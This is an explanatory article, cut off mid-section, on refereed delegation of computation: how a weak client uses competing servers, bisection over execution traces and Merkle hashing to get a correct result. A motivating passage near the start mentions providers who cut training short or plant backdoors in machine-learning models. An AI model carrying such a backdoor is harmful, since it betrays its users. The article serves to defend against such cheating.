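# Refereed delegation of computation: checking a result with two competing servers, one of them honest

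## What problem does refereed delegation solve?

Refereed delegation of computation lets a weak computer, the client, get a correct result from stronger computers it does not trust. The client sends the same program and input to two or more servers. If their answers differ, the client questions the servers under fixed rules until it can tell which answer is wrong. This questioning takes far less work than the computation itself. The result is correct as long as at least one server follows the rules, and the client does not need to know which one. The cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed the method in three papers between 2011 and 2013. The word "refereed" comes from refereed games, an older model in complexity theory in which two competing provers argue before a weak referee.

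Canetti, Riva and Rothblum wrote *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) with cloud computing in mind, where a customer rents processing time from a company and sees only the results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from a more recent case, machine learning. A lazy provider might train a model for less time than it claims and return an approximate result, and a malicious one could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers.

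Suppose a client needs the result of a program that runs for a trillion steps, but can run only about ten million steps itself. It hires two servers to run the program, and one returns 4,181 while the other returns 4,187. The client can't rerun the whole program to find out which result, if either, is correct.

### The simple remedies

The client could trust one server, which takes no extra work but gives no protection against a wrong answer. For some problems, the client can check the answer directly. For example, it can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them. A long simulation or a training run usually has no such shortcut, and the client can't tell by looking whether 4,181 or 4,187 is correct.

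The client could hire a third server and take the majority answer. This takes three executions instead of two, and it works only if two of the three servers are honest. In general, a vote needs 2k + 1 servers to tolerate k dishonest ones, whereas refereed delegation needs k + 1. An honest majority is also less safe to assume than it looks, because servers may run the same faulty software or collude. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, point out that if the client pays servers for giving the same output, they can agree on one without doing the work.

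The client in the example cannot settle disagreements between the two servers by redoing the computation, because it cannot run a trillion steps even once. If it knew a trusted third party who could, it might as well have given that party the job to begin with, as Arun and colleagues observe. Kong and colleagues describe two schemes in which the client recomputes only occasionally, to deter the servers from cheating, but both still require a client that can run the whole program. Even for such a client, recomputing after every disagreement takes little work on average only if disputes are rare, and one dishonest server can force a full recomputation every time by returning nonsense.

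### Looking inside the computation

All of these remedies rely only on the computation's final answer. To do better, the client has to ask about the intermediate steps, so it needs a way to describe them.

A configuration is the complete state of a computation at one moment. A Turing machine is the standard theoretical model of a computer, with a tape for memory and a head that moves along it. Its configuration includes the contents of the memory tapes, the machine's internal state and the position of the head that reads the input (Rothblum, 2026, *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*). If the machine uses S cells of memory, one configuration takes a number of bits proportional to S. The execution trace is the sequence of all T configurations from the first step to the last. Kong and colleagues picture the trace as a table with T rows and S columns.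 The top row holds the input, and the last row in use holds only the answer.

In a deterministic program, each row of the table determines the next. So each input has exactly one correct table, and any two servers that follow the program produce it.

The client could ask both servers for their whole tables and look for the first row where they differ. Arun and colleagues mention this as an option for short computations. But if the trillion-step program has a million bits of memory, the table has 10¹⁸ bits, and reading it would take the client far longer than running the program.

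Questioning a single server about a few rows takes less work. Rothblum describes a protocol of this kind, called cut-and-choose. The server sends the configuration it claims to have reached halfway through. The client tosses a coin to decide whether to examine the first half or the second, asks for the midpoint of that half, and so on. After log₂ T exchanges, about 40 for a trillion steps, a single step remains, and the client can check it alone. An honest server always passes and does hardly any work beyond running the program, but a dishonest server nearly always passes too. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, but the server can confine the error to one half. With probability 1/2 the client picks the other half, where everything is true, and can no longer find the error. To catch the server, the client must pick the half with the error at every halving,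 which happens with probability 1/T, or one in a trillion for the program in the example.

The client could find an error in one server's trace by bisection (a binary search over the trace) if it knew which half to examine at each stage. A second server that has run the program correctly can supply that information. If the two servers start from the same input and end with different answers, their traces must change from matching to differing at some row. The client can find that row by bisection and check the one step that leads to it.

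### The definition

According to the abstract of *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the client determines the correct answer "as long as even a single server is honest". Canetti, Riva and Rothblum make this guarantee precise with three conditions. Let f be the function the client wants to evaluate, x the input and n the length of x.

- If any one server is honest, the client outputs f(x) with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the other servers do.
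- The client's work is at most quasi-linear in n, that is, n multiplied by some power of log n.
- An honest server's work is polynomial in the cost of evaluating f.

The correctness condition requires that the client end up with f(x), not just that it detect fraud. A client that uses only one server and catches it cheating still has no answer. The phrase "whatever the other servers do" covers servers that coordinate with one another and know the protocol in advance, so the client still gets the right result if nine of ten servers collude. The condition allows a small error ε because, in most protocols, the client may happen to ask a random question to which a dishonest server's false answer looks true.

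Without the bound on the client's work, a client could trivially meet the correctness condition, with ε = 0, by ignoring its servers and computing f(x) alone. A quasi-linear bound is close to the minimum if the client has to read its own input, since reading takes linear time. For an input of 100,000 symbols, n log₂ n is about 1.7 million, which is feasible for a client that can perform ten million steps. The bound also allows a dispute of log T exchanges, since log T is at most a constant multiple of log n for any T that is polynomial in n.

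The honest server's work must be limited so that a real server can do it. In the classical theory of interactive proofs, the prover has unlimited computing power, and Kong and colleagues note that even an honest prover may carry a heavy burden in proving its result. No company can sell a service that needs unlimited computing power. The limit is loose, however. A server that needed the square of a trillion steps would meet it and be useless, so the practical overhead has to be worked out for each protocol. Kong and colleagues combine a hash-based protocol with payments and reduce the server's overhead to a factor of log S.

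The definition puts no such limit on dishonest servers, and two kinds of soundness differ on this point. A protocol is statistically sound if a cheating server fails with high probability, whatever its computing power. It is computationally sound if a cheating server fails unless it can break a cryptographic assumption, for instance by finding two different files with the same hash. Under computational soundness, "whatever the other servers do" means whatever they can do in a feasible amount of time. The difference is small for most clients today, but it matters more to someone who worries that a hash function may turn out to be weak, or who wants a theorem with no unproven assumption.

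### What the guarantee leaves out

Refereed delegation guarantees nothing if no server is honest. If two servers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Different wrong answers do cause a dispute, but the client may still end up with one of them. Arun and colleagues note that in their protocol, if all k servers are dishonest, the referee exposes k − 1 of them and then accepts the last one's wrong output. Kong and colleagues also allow the dispute procedure to give an arbitrary verdict when both servers are dishonest, and they rely on the payments to prevent that situation.

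Honesty is also a stricter requirement than giving the right answer. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, define an honest prover as one that runs the algorithm the protocol specifies. If a server returns the correct answer, 4,181, but then misreports a configuration during the dispute, perhaps because it kept poor records, it is not honest by this definition. Its opponent may then win with 4,187. A client that relies on the guarantee therefore assumes that one server will both compute the result correctly and answer every question in the dispute correctly.

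*Refereed Learning* also notes that the known protocols suit only deterministic, fully specified computations on inputs that the client can read in full. A program that uses random numbers can still qualify if the client includes the random seed in the input. Deciding which of two models is more accurate does not qualify when the client can only query the models and cannot see their code.

Within those limits, assuming that one of two servers is honest is weaker than assuming that two of three are. A client can make the assumption more plausible by hiring companies with different owners and software, but the protocol does not test whether it holds.

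### Three papers, two protocols

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum gave two quite different protocols that meet the definition, and spread them over three publications.

The 2011 paper, presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, contains the protocol that searches execution traces. The protocol works for any efficiently computable function. In each round the client sends questions and the servers answer, and the number of rounds is logarithmic in the length of the computation. Its soundness is computational and rests on a collision-resistant hash function, which shrinks data of any length to a short fingerprint so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The paper also adapts the protocol to ordinary X86 processors and reports on Quin, a prototype for Windows programs.

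*Two protocols for delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2012) presents a refereed delegation protocol that needs one round and no cryptography. It treats the computation as a circuit, a fixed network of gates arranged in layers through which the input passes once. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is its number of layers. The protocol covers circuits in the class log-space uniform NC. "NC" means that the size is polynomial in the input length while the depth grows only as a power of that length's logarithm, which is roughly what makes a computation easy to run in parallel. "Log-space uniform" means that a machine with very little memory can generate the circuit's description, so the client does not have to store a network far larger than it could evaluate. Despite its title, the paper also gives two more protocols, which use a single server and a lengthy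 public preparation stage and are not refereed delegation.

The journal article of 2013, in *Information and Computation*, brings the trace-searching protocol and the one-round protocol together.

### Compared with a single server

A single server can also convince a weak client, in theory with about as little work for the client. According to Rothblum, Joe Kilian's 1992 argument system already allowed verification in time nearly linear in the input and polylogarithmic in T. The advantage of adding a second server depends on the protocol. In the trace-searching protocol, it mainly avoids the work of generating a proof. Arun and colleagues report that a cryptographic proof takes at least four orders of magnitude more work than running the program (over a minute for one forward pass of a network with 125 million parameters), while the total overhead of having two servers do the same job starts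 at a factor of 2. These figures are from early 2025, and several members of the team work for Gensyn, a company developing the refereed alternative, but the gap would still be wide if the figures were considerably biased. In the one-round protocol, the second server reduces the rounds and assumptions needed. A lone server can prove statements about shallow circuits without cryptography, but this takes many rounds. *How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) showed that a lone server needs only one round for everything computable in polynomial time if soundness rests on a cryptographic assumption about private information retrieval, a technique for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. Two servers make it possible to combine a single round with statistical soundness. However, searching the trace still requires a hash function and logarithmically many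 rounds, and the one-round protocol works only for shallow circuits.

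## What was known about competing provers before 2011?

Complexity theorists studied competing provers for two decades before anyone used them to delegate a computation. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) introduced the model in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, in which a weak verifier consults a truthful, all-powerful oracle over a line on which an adversary can alter some of the messages. By repeating a question often enough, the verifier can be almost sure of receiving one true answer, but it can't tell which answer is true. The problem is essentially the same if the verifier has several oracles on separate lines and at least one is truthful. Feige and colleagues compare the situation to a court where a judge with little time hears two lawyers who both know the case thoroughly. One lawyer wants the judge to learn the facts, because his client then wins, and the other wants to mislead the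 judge.

### The refereed game

Later work mostly uses two provers with fixed sides. A language, in complexity theory, is a set of strings, for example all the positions in a board game from which White can force a win. The referee receives a string x and has to decide whether x is in the language. A yes-prover argues that it is, and a no-prover argues that it is not. Both have unlimited computing power. The referee can toss coins but has only time polynomial in the length of x, and it exchanges private messages with each prover. Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, say that a language has a refereed game with error ε if some referee meets two conditions:

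- If x is in the language, the yes-prover has a strategy that makes the referee accept with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the no-prover does.
- If x is not in the language, the no-prover has a strategy that makes the referee reject with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the yes-prover does.

The honest prover is the one that is right and plays this winning strategy. The outcome is only a yes or a no, but a referee can get a longer result, such as a number, by asking about one bit at a time.

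### Playing out the dispute

The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that the referee can check. One example is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ, where the colouring is the proof. The referee asks both provers for a proof and answers "yes" if it receives a valid one and "no" otherwise. The "no" is correct because the honest prover would have sent a valid colouring if one existed, whereas a single prover of unknown honesty might have hidden it.

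Many problems have no short proof either way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. Feige and colleagues gave a protocol for all of it, in which the provers settle their disagreement by playing a game against each other. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, illustrates the link between PSPACE and games with statements of the following kind, in which every variable is 0 or 1:

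*There is an x such that for every y there is a z for which (x = 1 or y = 1) and y = z.*

The referee turns the statement into a game. The yes-prover chooses values for the variables that follow "there is", and the no-prover chooses values for those that follow "for every". They choose in the order the variables appear in the statement.

1. The referee asks both provers whether the statement is true, and stops if they agree.
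2. The yes-prover chooses x, and the referee passes the choice on.
3. The no-prover chooses y, and the referee passes that on too.
4. The yes-prover chooses z.
5. The referee puts the three values into the formula. If the formula holds, the yes-prover wins, and otherwise the no-prover does.

This statement is true, and an honest yes-prover wins by choosing x = 1 and then copying y into z. The statement would be false if z came before y, because the no-prover could wait for z and then set y to the opposite value. In general, a prover that is right about the statement starts in a winning position and keeps it with perfect play. The referee only checks that the moves are legal and looks at the final position. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but the dispute takes 100 moves and one evaluation of the formula.

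The protocol extends to any number of provers. The referee picks two that disagree, runs the protocol between them, discards the loser and repeats until the remaining provers agree. An honest prover never loses, so it is among those that remain.

None of this requires secrecy or coin tosses. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer had already proved in 1981 that public arguments of this kind, judged by a polynomial-time referee, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Feige and colleagues showed that secret coin tosses do not let the referee decide any more problems as long as the provers' messages are public. In their proof, a machine replaces the provers by searching the tree of all possible conversations. At the end of each conversation, it counts the coin-toss sequences that fit the conversation and lead the referee to accept. Working back towards the root, it takes the highest count where the yes-prover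 moves, the lowest where the no-prover moves, and the sum where the referee moves. The answer is "yes" if the total at the root is more than half the number of possible coin-toss sequences. The tree is exponentially large, but the machine only needs to store the path it is on, so polynomial memory is enough.

The proof assumes that the cheating prover sees the honest prover's message before replying. If the honest prover always replied last, the referee could test any assertion. It would take one bit from each prover and answer "yes" if the bits differ, and the honest prover would choose its bit to make the referee's answer correct. Private channels fall between these two cases, since neither prover knows what the other has sent. Feige and colleagues left open whether private channels let the referee decide problems outside PSPACE.

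### What private messages add

A game with hidden moves is harder to analyse than one played in the open. Suppose each prover sends the referee one bit, and the yes-prover wins if the bits match. A no-prover that saw the other bit first would always win. When both bits are hidden, neither prover can do better than tossing a coin, so each wins half the time.

Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor showed in 1995 that, with private messages, a referee can decide any problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time 2^p(n), where n is the length of the input and p is some polynomial. But their result used an exact threshold: the yes-prover could force acceptance with probability at least 1/2 when the answer was yes, and less than 1/2 when it was no. The difference might be far too small for a referee to notice. Feigenbaum recounts that they did not know whether the result would still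 hold with a clear gap, such as at least 2/3 against at most 1/3.

Feige and Kilian (1997) showed in *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)* that the problems these games can decide depend on the number of rounds. With a clear gap, games with polynomially many rounds decide exactly the problems in EXP, and games with one round decide exactly those in PSPACE.

EXP contains PSPACE, because a deterministic machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations and loops forever if it repeats one. Theorists expect EXP to be strictly larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. EXP is provably larger than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which is all the referee could decide alone. The many-round result therefore shows, without any unproven assumption, that competing provers let a weak referee decide more than it could alone.

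Each equality combines two proofs, one that every problem in the class has such a game, and one that no other problem does. Feige and Kilian constructed the games for EXP. Bisection suggests why polynomially many rounds might be enough, since an execution trace with 2^p(n) rows takes only p(n) halvings. However, a single row may also be exponentially long, so the referee can't read it, and hashing the row doesn't protect against provers who can find collisions. According to Gutoski and Watrous, Feige and Kilian's construction is based on arithmetization, which replaces logical formulas with polynomials.

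The proof that these games never go beyond EXP comes from game theory. Suppose that the referee's coin tosses and all the messages add up to at most m bits, where m is polynomial in the length of x. A machine with exponential time can then decide the outcome without any provers:

1. It simulates the referee on every possible sequence of coin tosses and replies, and writes out the complete game tree, which has at most about 2^m endings.
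2. It marks which points in the tree look the same to each prover, given the messages that the prover has seen.
3. It computes the highest probability of acceptance that the yes-prover can guarantee.
4. It answers "yes" if that probability is at least 1 − ε and "no" if it is at most ε. By the definition of a refereed game, one of these must be the case.

Step 3 is the difficult one because a prover must act the same way at all points it can't tell apart, so the machine can't work backwards from the endings as it could for a public game. Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm for this step that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree, provided that both players remember everything they have seen and done. Such a player's strategy can be described by one weight for each sequence of the player's own moves, which lets linear programming solve the problem. The tree has exponential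 size, and a polynomial of an exponential is still exponential, so the whole procedure stays within EXP.

Feige and Kilian proved both directions of the equivalence between one-round games and PSPACE. In their game for PSPACE, the provers compete over sums of a polynomial, and the one-round delegation protocol later built on this game. To prove the other direction, they had to find good strategies using very little memory. A prover's strategy in one round is an exponentially large table that gives the probability of each answer to each question. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, describes their algorithm as guessing the entries one after another and reading each only once, so it never has to store the table.

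A lone prover can also convince a referee of anything in PSPACE, but only over many rounds. Gutoski notes that one round with one prover can't be enough unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes above NP, and few theorists expect it to collapse. A competing prover therefore appears to save rounds even when it doesn't let the referee decide more problems. Gutoski still listed as open the question of which problems can be decided by games with a fixed number of rounds greater than one.

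### Provers that cannot confer

Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced multi-prover interactive proofs in 1988, which inspired Feige and colleagues. These proofs also use several untrusted provers, but the provers are all on the same side and may all lie. They can agree on a story beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. In a refereed game, by contrast, one prover must be honest, and if there are more than two provers, the dishonest ones may coordinate freely.

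The map-colouring problem shows how much these assumptions differ. A map of four countries that all border one another has six borders and cannot be coloured with only three colours so that neighbours differ. Two provers in separate rooms both claim that it can. The referee picks a border at random and asks one prover for the colours of the two countries on it. It then picks one of the two countries at random and asks the other prover for that country's colour. It accepts if the two neighbours have different colours and the provers agree on the country they were both asked about.

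Any list of colours the second prover answers from must give two neighbouring countries the same colour. The referee picks their border with probability 1/6. The first prover has to name two different colours for it, so it contradicts the list on at least one of the two countries, and the referee asks about that country with probability at least 1/2. Each attempt therefore exposes the provers with probability at least 1/12, even though neither is honest, and their chance of surviving 100 attempts is below one in 5,000. But if the provers can talk, the second one repeats whatever colour the first one gave, and they pass every time.

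In the refereed protocol for NP, talking to each other would not have helped the provers deceive the referee. If one prover is honest and says that no colouring exists, the referee asks the other for a complete colouring and finds a mistake in it. The protocol can fail when both provers lie. If three colours are enough for a map but both provers claim that they are not, the referee receives no colouring and gives the wrong answer, even if the provers have never communicated. Keeping the provers apart and having an honest one are therefore separate assumptions, and neither guarantees the other.

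Some refereed games still need secrecy. The protocol in which the provers play out a game works even if everyone hears every message, but the results for private messages need channels on which the dishonest prover can't eavesdrop. Multi-prover proofs need the provers to be isolated from each other, because, as *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) points out, provers who all see every message amount to a single prover.

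As far as anyone knows, isolated provers can prove more than competing ones. Two isolated provers can prove any "yes" answer in NEXP, the class of problems for which a "yes" has a proof of exponential length, in one round. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor found that games in which the yes-prover forgets some of what it has seen and done, while its opponent has a perfect memory, capture the same class. This makes sense because two provers who can't communicate are like one who answers each question without remembering the other. For a client that wants a result, the advantage of competing provers is that the referee always reaches a verdict, and a "no" is as reliable as a "yes". Isolated provers can establish only a "yes", and if they fail to convince the referee, it can't tell whether their claim was false or they just didn't cooperate.

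### Why these results did not yet give delegation

A polynomial-time referee can run any polynomial-time program itself, so the theorems are trivially true for the programs people want to outsource. On an input of 100,000 symbols, a program that takes n³ steps needs 10¹⁵ steps. That is within the referee's polynomial limit but far more than a client restricted to quasi-linear work can do.

The definition of a refereed game also places no limit on the honest prover's work, requiring only that a winning strategy exist. To play the quantified-formula game perfectly, a prover has to know which positions are winning, and for 100 variables the obvious way to find out is to search about 10³⁰ assignments. A complexity theorist can assume the prover is able to do this, because the aim is to learn what the referee can be convinced of. Applying the theorems to smaller problems does not guarantee a strategy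 that a real server could carry out in practice.

Aaronson and Wigderson came close to refereed delegation in 2009, though for a different purpose. They scaled Feige and Kilian's games down by an exponential, so that the game for EXP became one for P, and the number of rounds went from polynomial in the input length to polynomial in its logarithm. In their setting, two players each hold half of the input, and two competing provers know all of it. Kol and Raz (2014) explain in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* that the aim was to connect the number of bits exchanged with the difficulty of computing a function. The players had unlimited computing power, so reducing communication did not limit how much computation anyone did.

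The requirement that provers be efficient came from research on delegating to a single server. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave a proof system in which the prover's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit. If the circuit has a simple enough description, the verifier's work depends mainly on the circuit's depth. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum then required the same efficiency of competing provers. Kol and Raz independently developed a similar one-round protocol and also had the idea of delegating to competing clouds.

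If the honest prover needs less computing power, it is also reasonable to assume that the dishonest one has less. Feige and colleagues allowed cheating provers to break cryptosystems and forge signatures. A client whose servers are ordinary companies can settle for computational soundness and use a hash function.

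## How does binary search find the disputed step?

The trace-searching protocol uses hashes to keep its messages short, but the search doesn't need cryptography. The search is easiest to follow if we assume the servers send whole configurations. The program is deterministic and runs for T steps. Configuration 0 holds the input and configuration T holds the answer.

If both servers give the same answer, the client accepts it. In that case neither the client nor the servers have any extra work, as *Specular* (2022) points out in its summary of the method. If the answers differ, the client builds configuration 0 from the program and the input, so there is nothing to dispute about the start. It asks each server for configuration T and rejects a server whose configuration T does not contain the answer it gave. Then it searches:

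1. Set a = 0 and b = T.
2. Ask both servers for configuration m, where m is halfway between a and b, rounded down if necessary.
3. If the two reports are identical, set a = m. If they differ, set b = m.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until b = a + 1.
5. Run the program for one step from configuration a. Reject a server if its report of configuration b differs from the result, and accept the other server's answer.

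Each query halves the distance between a and b, so only one step remains after log₂ T queries, rounded up. For a trillion steps, that is 40 queries.

### A worked example

For example, a program starts with x = 1 and replaces x by 3x + 1 mod 17 eight times. "Mod 17" means the remainder after division by 17, so 13 becomes 6, because 3 × 13 + 1 = 40 and 40 leaves a remainder of 6. The configuration is the current value of x. One server runs the program correctly. The other reports 6 instead of 5 after step 6 and continues from the wrong value.

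| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | 1 | 4 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Dishonest server | 1 | 4 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The client sees only the two answers, 15 and 7, and begins with a = 0 and b = 8.

- It asks for the value after step 4. Both servers report 2, so a becomes 4.
- It asks for the value after step 6. The servers report 5 and 6, so b becomes 6.
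- It asks for the value after step 5. Both report 7, so a becomes 5.

Only step 6 remains. The client computes 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17. The dishonest server reported 6, so the client rejects that server's result and accepts the honest server's result, 15.

The dishonest server carried out steps 7 and 8 correctly, starting from a false value. If the client had checked only the last step of that server's trace, it would have found that 2 does lead to 7 and noticed nothing wrong.

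### Why the honest server wins

Throughout the search, the servers have reported the same configuration at a and different configurations at b. This is true at the start, and step 3 keeps it true whether or not their reports match. When the search ends, the servers therefore agree on the configuration before the remaining step and disagree on the one after it.

The honest server reports only true configurations, so if both servers report the same configuration at a, it must be true. The client can rely on it without checking it or knowing which server is honest. The client then runs one step from this configuration to get the true configuration at b. Only the honest server's report matches the result, so the client rejects the other server and accepts the honest server's answer, which is f(x).

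Kong and colleagues give a slightly different proof that an honest server can't lose. In their protocol, the client rules against a server only when it finds a specific mistake, and a server that follows the protocol makes none.

In the version with whole configurations, the client tosses no coins, and the error ε in the definition of refereed delegation is zero. A dishonest server gains no advantage from unlimited computing power or from seeing all of the honest server's reports before making its own, as long as it can't send messages in the honest server's name.

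### Changing the story

The proof holds whatever the dishonest server reports. The server can make up each report when the client asks for it, and the reports don't have to come from a single false trace.

In the example, the client makes three queries, and each time the dishonest server can either match the honest report or contradict it. This gives eight possible patterns, each leading to a different one of the eight steps. The server can therefore choose which step the client checks, but it loses at any of them. If it matches every report, the search ends at step 8, where the client computes 15 from the agreed value 16 and sees that 7 is wrong. If it contradicts every report, the search ends at step 1, where the client computes 4 from the starting value.

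A dishonest server could also leave the true trace and return to it. Suppose it would report a wrong value, 9, after step 3 but the correct value, 2, after step 4. The client asks about step 4 first, finds that the servers agree, and never checks step 3. But the server's final answer is still wrong, so its reports must depart from the true trace again somewhere between steps 4 and 8, and the search finds such a place. If the server stayed on the true trace after step 4, its final answer would be correct and there would be no dispute.

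Binary search finds an agreed configuration followed directly by a disputed one, which is all the proof needs. The step between them is not always the first one on which the servers disagree. *VerSum*, by van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, describes the search as finding the first such step, which is accurate when the two traces separate once and never agree again.

### Different running times

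The procedure assumes that both servers report traces of the same length. But a program may run until some condition holds, and the servers may disagree on when that happened. Suppose the program in the example stops as soon as x reaches 16. The honest server stops after 7 steps. A server that reports 6 instead of 5 after step 6 gets the values 2, 7, 5 and 16 next, and stops after 10 steps. Both return 16, so the client has its result. But if the client pays for running time, as it does in Kong and colleagues' scheme, it also needs to know which step count is right.

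The client can search up to the end of the shorter run, as van den Hooff and colleagues do. First it checks that the servers disagree there. A configuration shows whether the program has halted, and in a correct run only the last configuration is halted. The server with the shorter run loses if it can't show a halted configuration at its claimed end. The other server loses if it reports a halted configuration at the same point, because it also claims that the program kept running. Kong and colleagues include both checks. If both servers pass, only one of the two configurations is halted, so they differ and the search can begin. In the example, the values after step 7 are 16 and 2. The client asks about steps 3, 5 and 6, and again isolates step 6.

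*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) defines a step so that a halted program stays in the same configuration. A server with a short run can then extend its trace to any length by repeating the last configuration, and the client compares the traces as usual. The paper also sets a maximum number of steps, which makes "did not finish in time" an outcome the servers can dispute like any other.

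Without such a maximum, a dishonest server could try to prolong the search by claiming an enormous running time. Searching only the shorter run prevents this, because the honest server states the true running time and the shorter claimed time can't exceed it.

### Silence and delay

A server might stop answering to avoid losing. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* and several related designs use a blockchain as the client. A blockchain is a ledger maintained by many computers that all repeat the same work, so it can do only a little computation. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes one such system, TrueBit, which sets a time limit for every reply. A party that misses the limit or sends a reply in the wrong form, such as one with too few configurations, loses immediately.

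With this rule, a server must answer on time to count as honest, so the time limit must be long enough to allow this. Few servers can store a whole trace, so they may have to recompute the configurations that the client asks for. For a program that takes a day to run, reaching the middle again takes 12 hours. If the server saves the latest agreed configuration and restarts from there, the second query takes at most a quarter of a run, the third an eighth, and so on, so all the queries together take less than one extra run.

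A dishonest server can still use all the time allowed for each query. TrueBit shortens the dispute by having one party post c configurations at once, evenly spaced over the disputed range. The other party then names the first one it disagrees with. This takes log T / log c rounds. With ten configurations per round, a dispute over a trillion steps takes 12 rounds instead of 40, but the first party has to post 120 configurations in total.

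Some computations need no search at all, because a server that knows the correct trace can point to the error itself. The same TrueBit paper gives the example of multiplying two matrices, where each entry of the result is a sum of products:

1. One server claims a result, and the other names an entry that it considers wrong.
2. The second server also sends the running totals of the sum that should produce this entry. The client checks that they begin at 0 and end at a value different from the one claimed.
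3. The first server must now point to a total that does not follow from the one before it. The client checks that single addition. If the first server is right about the error, it wins, and otherwise it loses.

If the claimed entry is correct, the second server's totals start out correct and end up wrong, so the first server can point to a mistake in them. If the entry is wrong, an honest second server sends totals that contain no mistake. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the client receives 1,001 totals and does one multiplication and one addition, while computing the whole product by the usual method takes a billion multiplications.

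### Randomness and steps that don't repeat

The proof also requires a single true trace. A program that uses random numbers meets this requirement if it generates them all from a seed in its input. The client can then repeat any random draw as an ordinary step. The client should choose the seed, because a server could otherwise try many seeds and keep the one that gives the result it prefers.

Anything else the program reads from outside, such as the time of day or a changing web page, can cause the same trouble. Nehab and Teixeira therefore require a self-contained machine, whose initial state holds all the information the computation needs.

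Some programs don't always give the same result for the same inputs. Parallel parts may finish in a different order on each run, and different processors may round numbers differently, which is a particular problem for neural networks. Two servers that both follow the program can then disagree, and the client may reject an honest one.

A dishonest server can take advantage of a step that has more than one valid result. Suppose that step 3 gives either 6 or 7, depending on which of two parallel parts finishes first. The honest server gets 6. The dishonest server reports 7, continues from there and falsifies the result of step 500. If its reports differ from the honest ones at every point after step 3, the search isolates step 3. The client runs that step itself and may well get 7, in which case it rejects the honest server and accepts an answer that contains the false value from step 500.

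One remedy is to run the program on a machine that behaves the same way everywhere. Nehab and Teixeira's prototype runs Linux on a software emulator of a RISC-V processor (an open processor design), so it can still run ordinary programs. The drawback is that the servers must run the computation inside the emulator.

*VerSum* instead restricts programs to functions that depend only on their arguments and change nothing outside themselves. The trace is a list of function calls and returned values, so a step can be much larger than a single processor instruction. In one example, a function G doubles the result of a function H, which adds 1 to its input. To check that G(5) is 22, the client runs G, which calls H(10). The agreed part of the trace already contains H(10) = 11, so the client doubles 11 without running H. Canetti and colleagues define steps as those of a Turing machine, but note that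 the protocol can be adapted to other models of computation, as long as the client can run any one step.

### The cost of sending whole configurations

Let S be the number of bits in a configuration. Each server sends S bits per query, so the client receives about 2S log₂ T bits during the search. The client also has to store a full configuration to run the last step. If one server sends its configurations and the other only reports whether they match its own, as in TrueBit, the client receives about half as much, but its work still grows as S log T.

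For the trillion-step program with a million bits of memory, the servers send 80 million bits in total, or 10 megabytes. If the client compares 64 bits at a time, it makes about 625,000 comparisons, well within its limit of ten million steps.

If the same program uses 16 gigabytes of memory, the servers send about 1.3 terabytes and the client makes 80 billion comparisons, 8,000 times as many as it can handle. If a program writes to a new memory cell at every step, S is about as large as T, and resolving the dispute takes the client more work than running the program. When the servers send whole configurations, the client's work stays quasi-linear, as refereed delegation requires, only if the program's memory is not much larger than its input.

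Most of this communication is redundant. A single step of a Turing machine changes only one cell on each tape, yet the client receives every cell 40 times from each server. The servers can avoid this by sending the Merkle root of each configuration, a short hash of the whole memory, instead of the configuration itself. According to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, sending complete states would remove the risk that two different configurations have the same hash, but would make the protocol more expensive.

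## How can the client check one step without holding the memory?

If the servers send short hashes, or digests, instead of whole configurations, the client can still see whether their reports match, so the search works as before. The client must then run one step of the program from the agreed configuration, which is harder because it has only a digest of what may be gigabytes of memory. A server has to supply the few cells that the step uses, and the client needs a way to check that their contents are correct.

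### Collision resistance

A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same digest. Collisions must exist, because there are infinitely many inputs but only finitely many digests (2²⁵⁶ if a digest is 32 bytes long). With a collision-resistant hash function, nobody can feasibly find one.

The formal definition covers a family of hash functions, from which a random key k selects one function H. An adversary receives the key and tries to find two different inputs x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′). The family is collision-resistant if every adversary with a feasible running time has only a negligible chance of success. Kong and colleagues assume that an adversary running for t steps succeeds with probability at most t²/2ⁿ, where n can be read as the length of the digest in bits. With 32-byte digests, n is 256, and an adversary that runs for 2⁸⁰ steps succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁶. Nobody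 has proved this bound for a real hash function, but it is what one would expect if digests behaved like random strings, since t digests form about t²/2 pairs that might match.

### A Merkle tree over eight cells

A Merkle tree hashes the memory in pairs, so a server can prove what a single cell contains without sending the whole memory. If the server hashed the memory as one long string, it would have to send the whole string. The tree is named after Ralph Merkle, and Canetti and colleagues cite his paper *A digital signature based on a conventional encryption function*.

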